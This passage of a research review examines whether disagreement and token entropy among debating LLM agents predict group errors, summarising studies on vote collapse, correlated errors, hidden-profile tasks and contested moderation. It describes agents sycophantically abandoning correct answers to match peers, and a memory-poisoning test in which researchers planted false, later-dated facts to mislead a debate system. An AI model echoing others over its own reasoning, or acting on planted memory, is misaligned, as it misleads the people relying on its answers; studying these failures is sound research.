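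One advantage of Collaborative Entropy over the scores of Tang and colleagues is that it is available before any debate begins, because it uses answers the models give independently in a blind round. It has not yet been tested as a predictor of how a debate will end.

Disagreement can also be useful when all the agents run the same model, if they approach the question differently. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, introduced DiverseAgentEntropy, which gives each of five agents a different question requiring the same fact. To test whether a model can name the city flower of Shanghai, for example, the method asks one agent directly, gives another a reworded question, and asks a third to explain how the city has used its flower in tourism marketing. Each agent is then paired with others whose answers differ, one at a time, and can keep or change its own. The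 process stops when all the agents agree, when every agent has kept its answer for two rounds, or when it reaches a fixed limit.

The score is the entropy of the final votes, with less weight for agents that changed their answers often. An agent that changed r times over R rounds gets a weight proportional to R − r + 1. Suppose that after three rounds, four agents agree and have never changed their answers, while a fifth disagrees and has changed twice. The fifth agent's share of the vote is 2/18, or 11%, instead of 20%, and the entropy is 0.50 bits instead of 0.72. If the fifth agent had ended up agreeing with the others, the score would be zero despite its two changes. Tang and colleagues count changed answers as a warning about the whole group, but this score uses them only to reduce the weight of the agent that changed.

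Across five sets of factual questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 0.792 for the best method based on repeating the original question. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 0.713 and 0.694. The method uses about 25 model calls per question, while the repetition methods use between 5 and 16. Feng and colleagues did not test the repetition methods with 25 answers, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. But results were worse when they removed either the varied questions or the meetings between agents.

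Their results also suggest why measuring disagreement after the discussion can help. On TruthfulQA questions where all five agents eventually agreed on the right answer, about 30% of the agents' first answers had been wrong. A score taken in the blind round would have marked many of these successes as doubtful. But discussion can also remove disagreement that should remain. Feng and colleagues gave the agents 50 questions that were based on false assumptions and whose answers the model definitely did not know. After discussion, the agents still disagreed on 36% of them, agreed on "I don't know" for 54%, and agreed on a wrong answer for the remaining 10%.

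## What happens to the signal once the agents see each other's answers?

In the experiment that tracked disagreement most closely, almost all of it disappeared after one round of exchange, whether or not the group was right. For *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Yang Shu had seven models from seven providers each label the same 600 pieces of code, written by seven other models, as correct or incorrect. The judges first answered blind, then went through three debate rounds. In each debate round, they saw the other six judges' previous verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, and decided again. Shu then ran the code against a full set of tests to see which verdicts were right.

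### What a flag on close blind votes would catch

The blind majority was right on 65.3% of the solutions that split the panel 4–3 and on 85.5% of the rest. These figures are enough to calculate how a simple alarm would perform.

| Blind vote | Majority right | Majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 split | 64 | 34 | 98 |
| Wider margin | 429 | 73 | 502 |
| All solutions | 493 | 107 | 600 |

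An alarm that flags every 4–3 split would flag 98 solutions and catch 34 of the 107 errors, so its recall is 32% and its precision 35%. It would catch twice as many errors as picking 98 solutions at random, which would catch about 17, but its AUROC is only 0.59.

Blind disagreement was more informative in another experiment. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 21% of the questions. If the accuracy reported for a single agent is the average of the five, the majority was right on about 42% of those questions and the unanimous answer was right on about 86% of the others. Flagging every question with any disagreement would then catch about half of the group's errors, and the group would be wrong on nearly 60% of the flagged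 questions. The difference between the experiments may come from the make-up of the groups, since copies of one model probably disagree mainly when that model is unsure, while seven different models may also disagree because some are weaker than others.

### One round removes most of the dissent

Software could not extract a verdict from some of the judges' responses. When this happened for a solution, Shu dropped it from all later rounds, which left 291 solutions with usable verdicts in every round.

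| Round | Unanimous | 4–3 splits | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

The first exchange produced 93% of the total rise in unanimity. This took only 240 changed verdicts, fewer than one per solution, because nearly all split votes had just one or two dissenters.

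The debate corrected two of the panel's 24 errors and added none. Before it, 16 of the errors came from split votes, but all 22 errors in round 3 were unanimous. The panel still split on only two solutions, and the majority was right on both, so using dissent as an alarm would have produced two false alarms and missed every error.

For these 291 solutions, however, the alarm had little value even before the debate. The blind panel split on 60% of the solutions, and those splits accounted for 67% of the errors, so split votes were only slightly more common among the errors than overall. An alarm on any dissent would have had an AUROC of 0.53. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 7.0% of the time in the blind round and 7.6% in round 3, so the debate made unanimity far more common without making it much less reliable.

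The individual judges improved. At most 86.3% of the blind verdicts were right, since every split vote with a right majority includes at least one wrong judge. By round 3, about 92.3% were right. This gain of at least six points barely changed the panel's accuracy, because most of the judges that improved had been outvoted by a right majority.

Shu also measured how the loss of dissent affects outside checks. The check ran each solution on a fifth of its test cases and used the result to replace one judge's vote. One vote can change the outcome only in a 4–3 split. In the blind round, replacing each judge in turn changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 trials, correcting it each time. In the later rounds, it changed no decisions. A rule that lets the tests overrule the whole panel could still change decisions after a debate, but it couldn't use the votes to choose which cases to apply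 it to.

### How much of this is due to the other agents?

Shu repeated the first debate round under three other conditions, starting from the same blind verdicts. In one, the judges took a second careful look without any information about their peers. In another, they saw their peers' real verdicts but no reasoning. In the third, they saw randomly drawn verdicts with stock justifications. The table covers the 280 solutions with usable verdicts in every condition.

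| Condition | Unanimous | Share of the rise under full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts | 78.2% | 69% |
| Second look, no peers | 83.6% | 80% |
| Real verdicts, no reasoning | 89.6% | 92% |
| Full debate | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the convergence would therefore have happened without any exchange. Compared with a second look alone, seeing peers' real verdicts raised unanimity by six points, and seeing their reasoning raised it by another 4.3 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1).

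Judges usually changed their verdicts to match the majority, but this is not clear evidence that they were following it. In the real debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority of the other six judges. However, there were only two possible verdicts and the majority was usually right, so judges correcting their own mistakes would mostly have moved the same way. When the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes still matched the majority shown. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so a judge would have seen a majority for "incorrect" only about 1% of the time. Judges that tended to switch to "correct" on a second look would have produced a similar figure. The 11-point difference in unanimity between real and random verdicts is better evidence that the displayed verdicts affect judges.

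Hao and colleagues ran similar controls on the questions that had divided their five agents. The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. The amount of change without peers depends heavily on the model and the instructions. It was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Asking for a second look can therefore change answers by itself, and part of Shu's 80% may come from how the prompt was worded.

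Peers still had an effect of their own. Of the answers that agents kept after reconsidering, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw its peers' choices. Of these 960 changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

The gains and losses cancelled out in the majority vote. Its accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 76.2% in the blind round and 77.35% after either a second look or a full exchange, although the exchange used 57% more tokens. One reason is that a lone right answer has little influence. When the researchers constructed the answers of an agent's four peers, the agent was right 14% of the time with one correct peer, 61% with two, and 89% with three.

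### The contested cases are mostly missing

A disagreement alarm would have been most useful on the solutions that Shu dropped. The 277 dropped in the first debate round included 86 of the 98 solutions with 4–3 splits and 81 of the panel's 107 errors. The collapse was therefore measured on mostly easy solutions, and we don't know whether the panel would have become unanimous on the dropped ones.

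One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of those 277 failures. Without it, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. But even that analysis covered only 298 of the original 600 solutions.

Flagging every solution that dropped out in the first debate round would predict the panel's errors better than flagging 4–3 vote splits, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.59. It would catch 76% of the errors with a precision of 29%. This result may be specific to one model and a limit of 400 tokens per response. Still, an operator who discards unreadable responses may lose useful information.

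The yes/no format also makes unanimity easier, because a dissenter that changes its verdict always joins the majority and judges that are wrong always agree. In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven. This result extends the finding beyond code, but not to tasks where agents can give many different wrong answers.

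### Entropy falls too

Token entropy also tends to fall from one round to the next. Zhao and colleagues compared the two rounds of 35,660 group runs and found that entropy was lower in the second round for 89.5% of them. The table shows how this varied by architecture, along with the average difference in accuracy between the group and a single agent.

| Architecture | Runs in which entropy fell | Accuracy compared with a single agent |
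|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 96.8% | −0.4 points |
| Centralized | 93.4% | −1.8 points |
| Debate | 88.9% | −2.0 points |
| Sequential | 78.8% | −5.8 points |

They classify 6.2% of runs as "genuine improvement", in which entropy fell and accuracy rose, and 83.4% as "possible anchoring", in which entropy fell and accuracy did not rise. The second label is misleading because it includes runs in which the answer was right and stayed right. On easy benchmarks such as grade-school word problems, most of the runs with this label presumably had the right answer from the start. A measure of harmful anchoring would count only the runs that began with a right answer somewhere in the group and ended with a wrong one.

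The meaning of "accuracy rose" is also unclear here. The text describes a change between rounds, but the accompanying figure compares the group with a single agent. If the phrase refers to the comparison in the figure, the 6.2% are runs in which the group was right and a single agent was wrong, which may have nothing to do with the second round.

Some of the fall in entropy may come from agents reading their own earlier answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured how likely two models were to choose a given answer before and after they stated it. The average probability rose from 45.9% to 93.0% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 77.7% to 98.7% for Inkling. Qian attributes the rise to merely having stated an answer, not to the debate. The same effect could lower entropy in the second round of other group runs, though Zhao and colleagues did not test for it.

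These results are about average entropy. The dispersion of entropy between agents can rise even while the average falls, and whether it did in these runs remains open.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how a group can settle on a mistake. The task was to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and the correct answer is 70. In a chain of four LLaMA-3.2-3B agents, the planner made an algebra error and arrived at 7, which is too small because every base must be above 9. The solver repeated this answer. The critic called the solution correct but gave a different wrong answer, 204, which the final agent accepted. In a chain of Qwen3-4B agents, each agent reworked the problem and the group reached 70. The Qwen agents' extra checking came with higher entropy, so lower entropy did not indicate better work in this example.

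### Sycophancy as a mechanism

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, may be one reason agents abandon right answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied it in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B agents. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, scored how far each agent echoed others without reasoning for itself. Across debate set-ups on CommonsenseQA, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents gave up right answers during a disagreement.

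The correlation probably overstates the effect because the two measures partly overlap. The scoring prompt tells GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, and agents that give up a right answer have often done just that.

A better test is to vary sycophancy directly. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony first. They tested the possible pairings. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% for two Qwen agents and from 79.0% to 82.1% for a Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent. The largest gap between the best and worst pairings on either benchmark was 5.9 points. They compared so many pairings that some of this spread must be chance. The worst pairings were usually two strong peacemakers, so sycophancy seems to do harm,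 but much less than the correlation suggests.

Agreement spreads right answers as well as wrong ones, so making agents more stubborn may not help. Hao and colleagues identified the fifth of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told them to stay independent. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Agents do not always change their answers after seeing each other's. Qian ran debates on 50 survey questions about political and social issues, which have no right answer. Agents ended with their original choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Their instructions had much more effect on what they wrote about each other's arguments. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. When Qian forced one agent to oppose its partner, the partner changed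 its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% otherwise. An alarm should therefore count the agents' answers and ignore how much they seem to argue.

These results are compatible with Shu's. Judges in Shu's experiment changed only 11.8% of their verdicts in the first debate round, not much more than the 3.4% to 7.8% of choices that changed in Qian's debates. In a panel of seven with one or two dissenters, a few changes are enough to produce unanimity.

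### Debate compared with a simple vote

If debate removes dissent without adding much information, a vote taken beforehand should do about as well as one taken afterwards. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this on seven benchmarks with groups of five agents. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 76.9% for a vote without debate and 73.8% for the best of nine debate set-ups. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

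Debate helped Qwen2.5-7B on professional medicine questions, where every debate set-up beat the blind vote. But on arithmetic, the model's accuracy fell from 99% with a blind vote to 67% with a vote after five rounds of ordinary debate. When agents copy one another, their errors are no longer independent, so a vote corrects fewer of those errors.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every group member that gave that answer. Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so the expected weights after one round are 6 and 4, which still give 60%. The probability of a correct answer is therefore a martingale,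 a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

In this model, expected disagreement falls even though average accuracy stays the same. In the example, the chance that two agents differ drops from 48% to 45.6% after one round, because a lucky or unlucky set of answers pushes all the agents in the same direction.

The model predicts the fall in disagreement that Shu found, but not how fast it happened. In a group of N identical agents, the first round can remove at most 1/N of the expected disagreement, which is a seventh for seven agents. Pairwise disagreement among Shu's judges fell by at least 87%. Those judges were seven different language models, which the simplest version of the theory does not cover, and the second-look control suggests that much of the fall had nothing to do with counting votes. The model also gives every answer equal weight regardless of how good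 the argument for it is, so it leaves out the main way debate could help.

### Why failed debates can still end in disagreement

All the errors in Shu's final round were unanimous, but Tang and colleagues found that most of their failed debates on grade-school mathematics ended in a split vote. The two results do not contradict each other, but no experiment has established why they differ, so the explanations below are conjectures.

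The answer format is probably part of the reason. Tang and colleagues' agents could answer with any number. If none of them finds the right one, they may hold several different wrong answers, with no majority to join. Shu's judges chose between two verdicts, and the panel always had a majority.

How the studies handled unreadable responses may also matter. Shu dropped the solutions that had them. If Tang and colleagues kept such solutions, the unreadable responses could have added to the disagreement in their failed debates.

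It is also possible that exchange removes most dissent in both settings and that the remaining dissent is concentrated in failures, because agents stop disagreeing on the questions they can settle. Average disagreement was indeed lower in Tang and colleagues' longer debates. Late disagreement would then predict failure with high precision, but it would miss every group that had settled on a wrong answer.

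Yao and colleagues' measure mixes these two kinds of failure. Their "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right and do not end with all agents right. A debate therefore counts as a collapse whether both agents keep their original answers or the right agent switches to the wrong one. In two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA, the rate was between 80% and 86%. Separating the two kinds of failure, and reporting disagreement after each round for failed and successful debates, would show which explanation is correct.

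### Acting on the blind round

Exchange removes dissent from later votes, but an operator can store the blind votes before the debate begins. Shu also recommends checking the close cases before any second look or exchange. In the experiment on code, a perfect check of the 98 solutions with 4–3 splits would have raised accuracy from 82.2% to 87.8%. The actual check, which replaced one judge's vote with the result of a partial test, improved accuracy on those 98 by 5.8 points, or about one point overall, and the confidence interval included zero. Since tests take little effort to run, running them on all 600 solutions would make more sense. Choosing cases by their blind vote is more useful when each check takes a lot of effort, as when a person has to read the answer.

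Another option is to hold a debate only when the blind answers differ. Hao and colleagues in effect did this, since their agents exchanged answers only on the questions that had divided them, and it improved on the blind vote by 1.1 points. But a second look at the same questions gained as much with 4,469 tokens per question instead of 7,019, so it seems the better use of the signal, at least for copies of one model.

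Other systems decide whether to debate from a single agent's first answer, which takes fewer model calls than a full blind round. In *Debate Only When Necessary*, Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025) average that answer's token probabilities and start a debate among three agents only if the average is at or below a threshold. On MUSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, this took 1.0 to 1.8 model calls per question, compared with 6 for a full debate. Accuracy was higher than with full debate for four of the five models and 0.2 points lower for the fifth, GPT-4o-mini.

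Selective debate can't explain all of these gains. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.02 calls per question, so it debated only about 3 of the 756 questions. Yet its accuracy was 1.5 points higher than a single agent's, or about 11 questions. The first answers must have been better, perhaps because the prompts differed.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) argue in *iMAD* that a model's confidence is too unreliable for deciding whether to start a debate, because wrong answers often come with high confidence. Their system asks one agent to answer, argue for an alternative and state its confidence in each. A small classifier then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, to decide whether to start one. The system used up to 92% fewer tokens than the methods they compared it with.

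In their data on grade-school mathematics, debate corrected the single agent's answer on 19.1% of questions and made a correct answer wrong on 14.0%. Debating every question therefore raised accuracy from 71.3% to 76.4%. A perfect rule that started a debate only when it would help would raise accuracy to 90.4%. But Fan and colleagues train their classifier on whether the first answer was right, not on whether debate corrected it, so it may learn to find errors in general, including those that no debate would fix.

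*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also starts with one agent and uses token probabilities to decide whether to involve more. None of these three systems bases the decision on disagreement between agents. To find out whether disagreement is worth the extra calls, researchers would need to compare it with token probabilities as a trigger for debate, using the same questions and the same total computation, and count how many first answers change from wrong to right and how many change from right to wrong.

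## When do agents fail in agreement, and when is disagreement harmless?

An alarm based on disagreement can miss a wrong answer that the agents agree on, or fire when some of them dissent from a right one. Both kinds of error can be counted from the results in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine language models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the most common label among 100 human annotators.

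| Panel's votes | Panel right | Panel wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 290 | 29 | 319 |
| Split | 430 | 251 | 681 |
| All pairs | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

An alarm that fires on any dissent would catch 90% of the panel's errors, but it would also fire on 60% of the correct verdicts. Its precision would be 37% and its AUROC 0.65. False alarms are therefore a bigger problem than missed errors for this panel, partly because any one of the nine judges can trigger the alarm. Even so, one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong, whereas Kohli calculates that the rate would have been about one in 5,000 if the judges' errors were independent.

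### How often models make the same mistake

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. An operator who relied on disagreement between two typical HELM models to detect errors would therefore miss 60% of the questions that both got wrong.

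More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The regression of Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement on HELM errors for two average models from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. This may be because better models avoid easy mistakes but still choose the most plausible wrong answers. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one are counted as sharing an error, and this happens more often with accurate models.

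In an extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, so a group made of these two models would in effect have only one agent. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Large mixed groups rarely agree completely on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found only 160 that all of them missed. Even on those, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. Flagging every question on which any of the 37 models dissented would therefore catch almost every wrong group answer, but it would presumably also flag most of the questions that the majority got right.

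Kohli summarises the overlap between judges as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

In this formula, k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that number is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, applied the formula to 21 judge configurations and found a correlation of 0.36, which also gives about 2.6 effective votes.

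The two panels differ in how much model family matters. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a new family adds more variety in errors than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three most similar pairs contained models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors to 0.46.

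A low effective number of votes means the panel's majority is less reliable than its size suggests. Disagreement can still be a useful warning if the agents' errors are correlated mainly because some items are harder than others, not because the agents share misconceptions. It was still informative in Kohli's data, where 91% of unanimous verdicts were right, compared with 63% of split ones.

Kohli argues that difficulty explains little of the correlation. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right on about 94% of the pairs instead of 72%, and allowing for difficulty removes only 7% of this gap. But Kohli measures difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and models may find different pairs hard. Ambiguous sentences do not fully explain the correlation, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators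 agreed.

### Low entropy and a wrong answer

Token entropy can similarly miss errors, because a model can write a wrong answer with little uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues found that 14.95% of all responses on six reasoning benchmarks were wrong and had below-median entropy. Since half of all responses fall below the median, about 30% of the low-entropy responses were wrong.

| Model or benchmark | Low entropy and wrong, as a share of all responses |
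|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 29.7% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.0% |
| AIME 2025 (olympiad qualifier) | 31.5% |

These rates depend heavily on how often a model is wrong overall. If entropy carried no information, a model that failed on 60% of questions would have a rate of 30%. The LLaMA models may therefore have high rates mainly because they were often wrong, not because their entropy was unusually misleading.

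The same problem affects the calibration error that Zhao and colleagues report alongside these rates. They convert mean entropy H into a confidence of 1/(1 + H), which is above 0.9 for the mean entropies in their temperature test. When confidence is nearly always that high, the gap between confidence and accuracy mostly reflects the failure rate. The calibration error and the rate of confident mistakes correlate at 0.989, but this is weak support for either measure if both mainly track how often the model fails.

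On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as web search and file readers, 40.8% of all responses had low entropy and were wrong. Low-entropy responses made up half of the total, so about 82% of them were wrong, not nearly half as Zhao and colleagues state. Roughly 18% were therefore right. Average accuracy across their models and architectures was about 11%, which implies that only about 4% of the other responses were right. Low entropy was still a favourable sign, but accepting every low-entropy answer would have meant accepting mostly wrong ones.

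If every agent in a group writes with near-certainty, their entropies vary little whether the group's answer is right or wrong, so measuring dispersion instead of average entropy would not show which answers are wrong.

### When each agent has only part of the evidence

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer without making a reasoning mistake, if each has only some of the relevant facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. It is based on hidden-profile experiments from social psychology, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option.

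In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, drive through a tunnel to East Town or go up to North Hill. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others do not:

- The river is just below the bridge.
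- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

The leaders must combine these facts to rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models. Before discussion, between 8% and 22% of agents chose the right option, depending on the model. After discussion, an average of 30.1% did, whereas single agents that received all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1%, while GPT-5-Nano did not improve. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, with 38.5% of participants right after discussion, compared with 60.4% of those who had all the facts from the start.

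A disagreement alarm is likely to miss these failures even in the blind round. The instructions for generating the tasks require the shared facts, combined with any one private fact, to favour the same wrong option. The groups also seem to have ended in agreement. When GPT-4.1 agents received cooperative instructions, 20.0% of agents and 20.0% of majorities were right, as one would expect if nearly every group was unanimous. Under strongly conflictual instructions, 25.8% of agents were right but no majority was. Disagreement in those groups would have set off the alarm, but it came from their instructions rather than from anyone finding the missing evidence.

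Longer discussion did not reliably help. The share of GPT-4.1 agents with the right answer rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then fell to 13.3% after twenty. This test used only three tasks, so the fall may be due to chance. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger groups do worse, because discussion raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. The evidence for a steady decline is weak because groups of six gained 20 points and the tasks differed between group sizes, with only five tasks for each of the larger sizes.

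Disclosure made a much bigger difference. When each agent had to reveal all its facts in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. In a lighter procedure, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and the group voted only after two rounds of this. Accuracy was then between 73% and 80% for the three models tested. The agents could evidently combine the facts once they had them, so operators may find it more useful to check what each agent has disclosed than to count votes.

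The benchmark does not show how common such failures are in practice, because Li and colleagues kept only 57 of the 200 tasks that GPT-4.1 generated. These were the tasks its agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when each agent had only its own. Systems that divide documents or logs among agents could fail the same way, but their facts will not always point so consistently to one wrong answer.

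Agents with different private evidence can even be equally uncertain. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the shop delivered. If each type is equally likely, both agents correctly report a 50% chance of a match, whatever they have seen. Pairwise differences, entropy dispersion and mutual information are all zero, although exchanging the two facts would settle the question. Average entropy can be used to detect the problem here because each agent's distribution has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. This may not work in a hidden-profile task, where the agents' facts can make them confident in the wrong option.

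In a more complex version with 60 test cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the underlying specifications gave it in all 60. Chu and Shen distinguish this failure, in which the messages cannot carry the necessary information, from cases where a sender leaves out the relevant fact or a recipient receives it but uses it badly. In one test, a model that had received a complete table of 1,024 entries looked up the wrong value in 3 of 25 cases, but made no errors with a larger reasoning allowance. The agents' votes don't show which of these causes is responsible, but a record of the facts that reached each agent can at least show whether something was missing.

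### Disagreement about values

On contested questions, agents can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Wawer and Chudziak had their panel of five differently prompted agents, all running GPT-5.4-Nano, decide whether to keep or remove each of 1,000 online comments drawn from a hate-speech collection. They classified each comment by whether at least four agents gave the same verdict and whether the agents' written reasons were similar. They compared these classes with how much human annotators had disagreed about the same comments, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

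| Agents' verdicts | Agents' reasons | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split 3–2 | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split 3–2 | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about comments where the agents gave similar reasons but different verdicts. One such comment accused an unnamed group of losing touch with reality and destroying what "we" had built. The agents noticed much the same features, but those concerned with harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those concerned with free expression and the law voted to keep it. The split looks like a conflict between values, but it could also come from a lack of context, since nobody could tell who the group was. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two.

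The panel split 3–2 on 76% of the comments. Five agents that each voted by tossing a fair coin would split 3–2 only 62.5% of the time, and less often if they shared any other probability of voting for removal. Such frequent splits suggest that the prompts made some agents lean towards removing comments and others towards keeping them, almost regardless of the content. Sending every 3–2 vote to a person would have meant human review of about three-quarters of the comments.

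Wawer and Chudziak tried to identify the quarter of comments about which people disagreed most. Their four-way classification, which uses the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts, had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy and 0.68 for the similarity of the reasons alone. With about 250 comments in the target group, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the improvement over vote entropy is probably real. The classification's advantage over similarity alone disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt, which suggests that the method needs agents that are deliberately given different perspectives.

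People disagreed more about comments on which the agents agreed for similar reasons than about those on which the agents agreed for different reasons (0.59 against 0.34). This conflicts with Wawer and Chudziak's suggestion to automate decisions on the first group. That group had only 41 comments, so the difference needs replication. It may arise because agents that agree for similar reasons sometimes all overlook the same objection.

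The AUROC of 0.72 measures how well the method predicts disagreement among people, not errors by the group, so it is not comparable with the figures for mathematics or factual questions, where a dissenting agent may have miscalculated. A contested comment may have no right answer. Sending it to a person is still useful, but the person must decide which concern should take priority rather than which agent made a mistake.

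This may also account for some of the false alarms in Kohli's panel. The judges tended to disagree more on sentence pairs that had divided the human annotators, although the correlation was only 0.30. Where the annotators were divided, a dissenting judge may have given a reasonable but less common reading.

### Contradictions in shared memory

Even on factual questions, removing a contradiction before the agents see it can do more harm than leaving it in. Some multi-agent systems keep facts from earlier conversations in a shared memory. When two facts conflict, the memory usually passes on only one. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compared this with passing on all the conflicting facts, along with who wrote each one and how well supported it was. In their system, DebateGraph, three agents debated and a judge gave the final answer.

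The researchers planted a false fact for each of 122 questions and dated it 30 days after the true one. When the agents saw the conflicting facts, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.116 to 0.456. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7. Token use was almost the same in both conditions.

The large gain depends on a change that Khan and colleagues made during the study. They had planned to let the memory retrieve at most 40 facts per question, and with that limit the gain on questions with a planted fact was only 0.084. They then found that the system had no chance to show the agents three-quarters of the contradictions, so they raised the limit to 200. The correction was reasonable, but the experiment as planned gives much weaker support. On a second dataset, based on Wikipedia passages, the overall gain was 0.032, with a confidence interval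 that included zero.

The comparison also favoured showing the conflict because the memory ranked newer facts above older ones, so an attacker could win by using a later date. A better ranking rule might narrow the gap. All the results come from one model, gpt-oss-120b. Giving the agents the entire conversation was still more accurate than any form of retrieval, but it used about 13 times as many tokens.

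The experiment shows how agents can come to agree because of the way a system filters evidence. Agents that all receive the same false fact, with no sign that anyone recorded a different one, have little reason to question it or disagree with one another. The experiment does not show that groups do better when their agents disagree, because these contradictions were between stored facts, not between the agents' answers.

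## Does the signal carry over to stronger models and to agents that use tools?

The signal carries over only in part. Most of the entropy results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters that answered questions without tools. In some larger models, higher entropy is associated with success instead of failure. When agents use tools, whether the tools work may matter more than how uncertain the agents are.

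### When higher entropy goes with success

Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with Qwen3-14B on four of their six benchmarks. High total entropy in the first round raised the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 17 percentage points (+0.166). They suggest that agents need some early uncertainty before they will refine one another's work.

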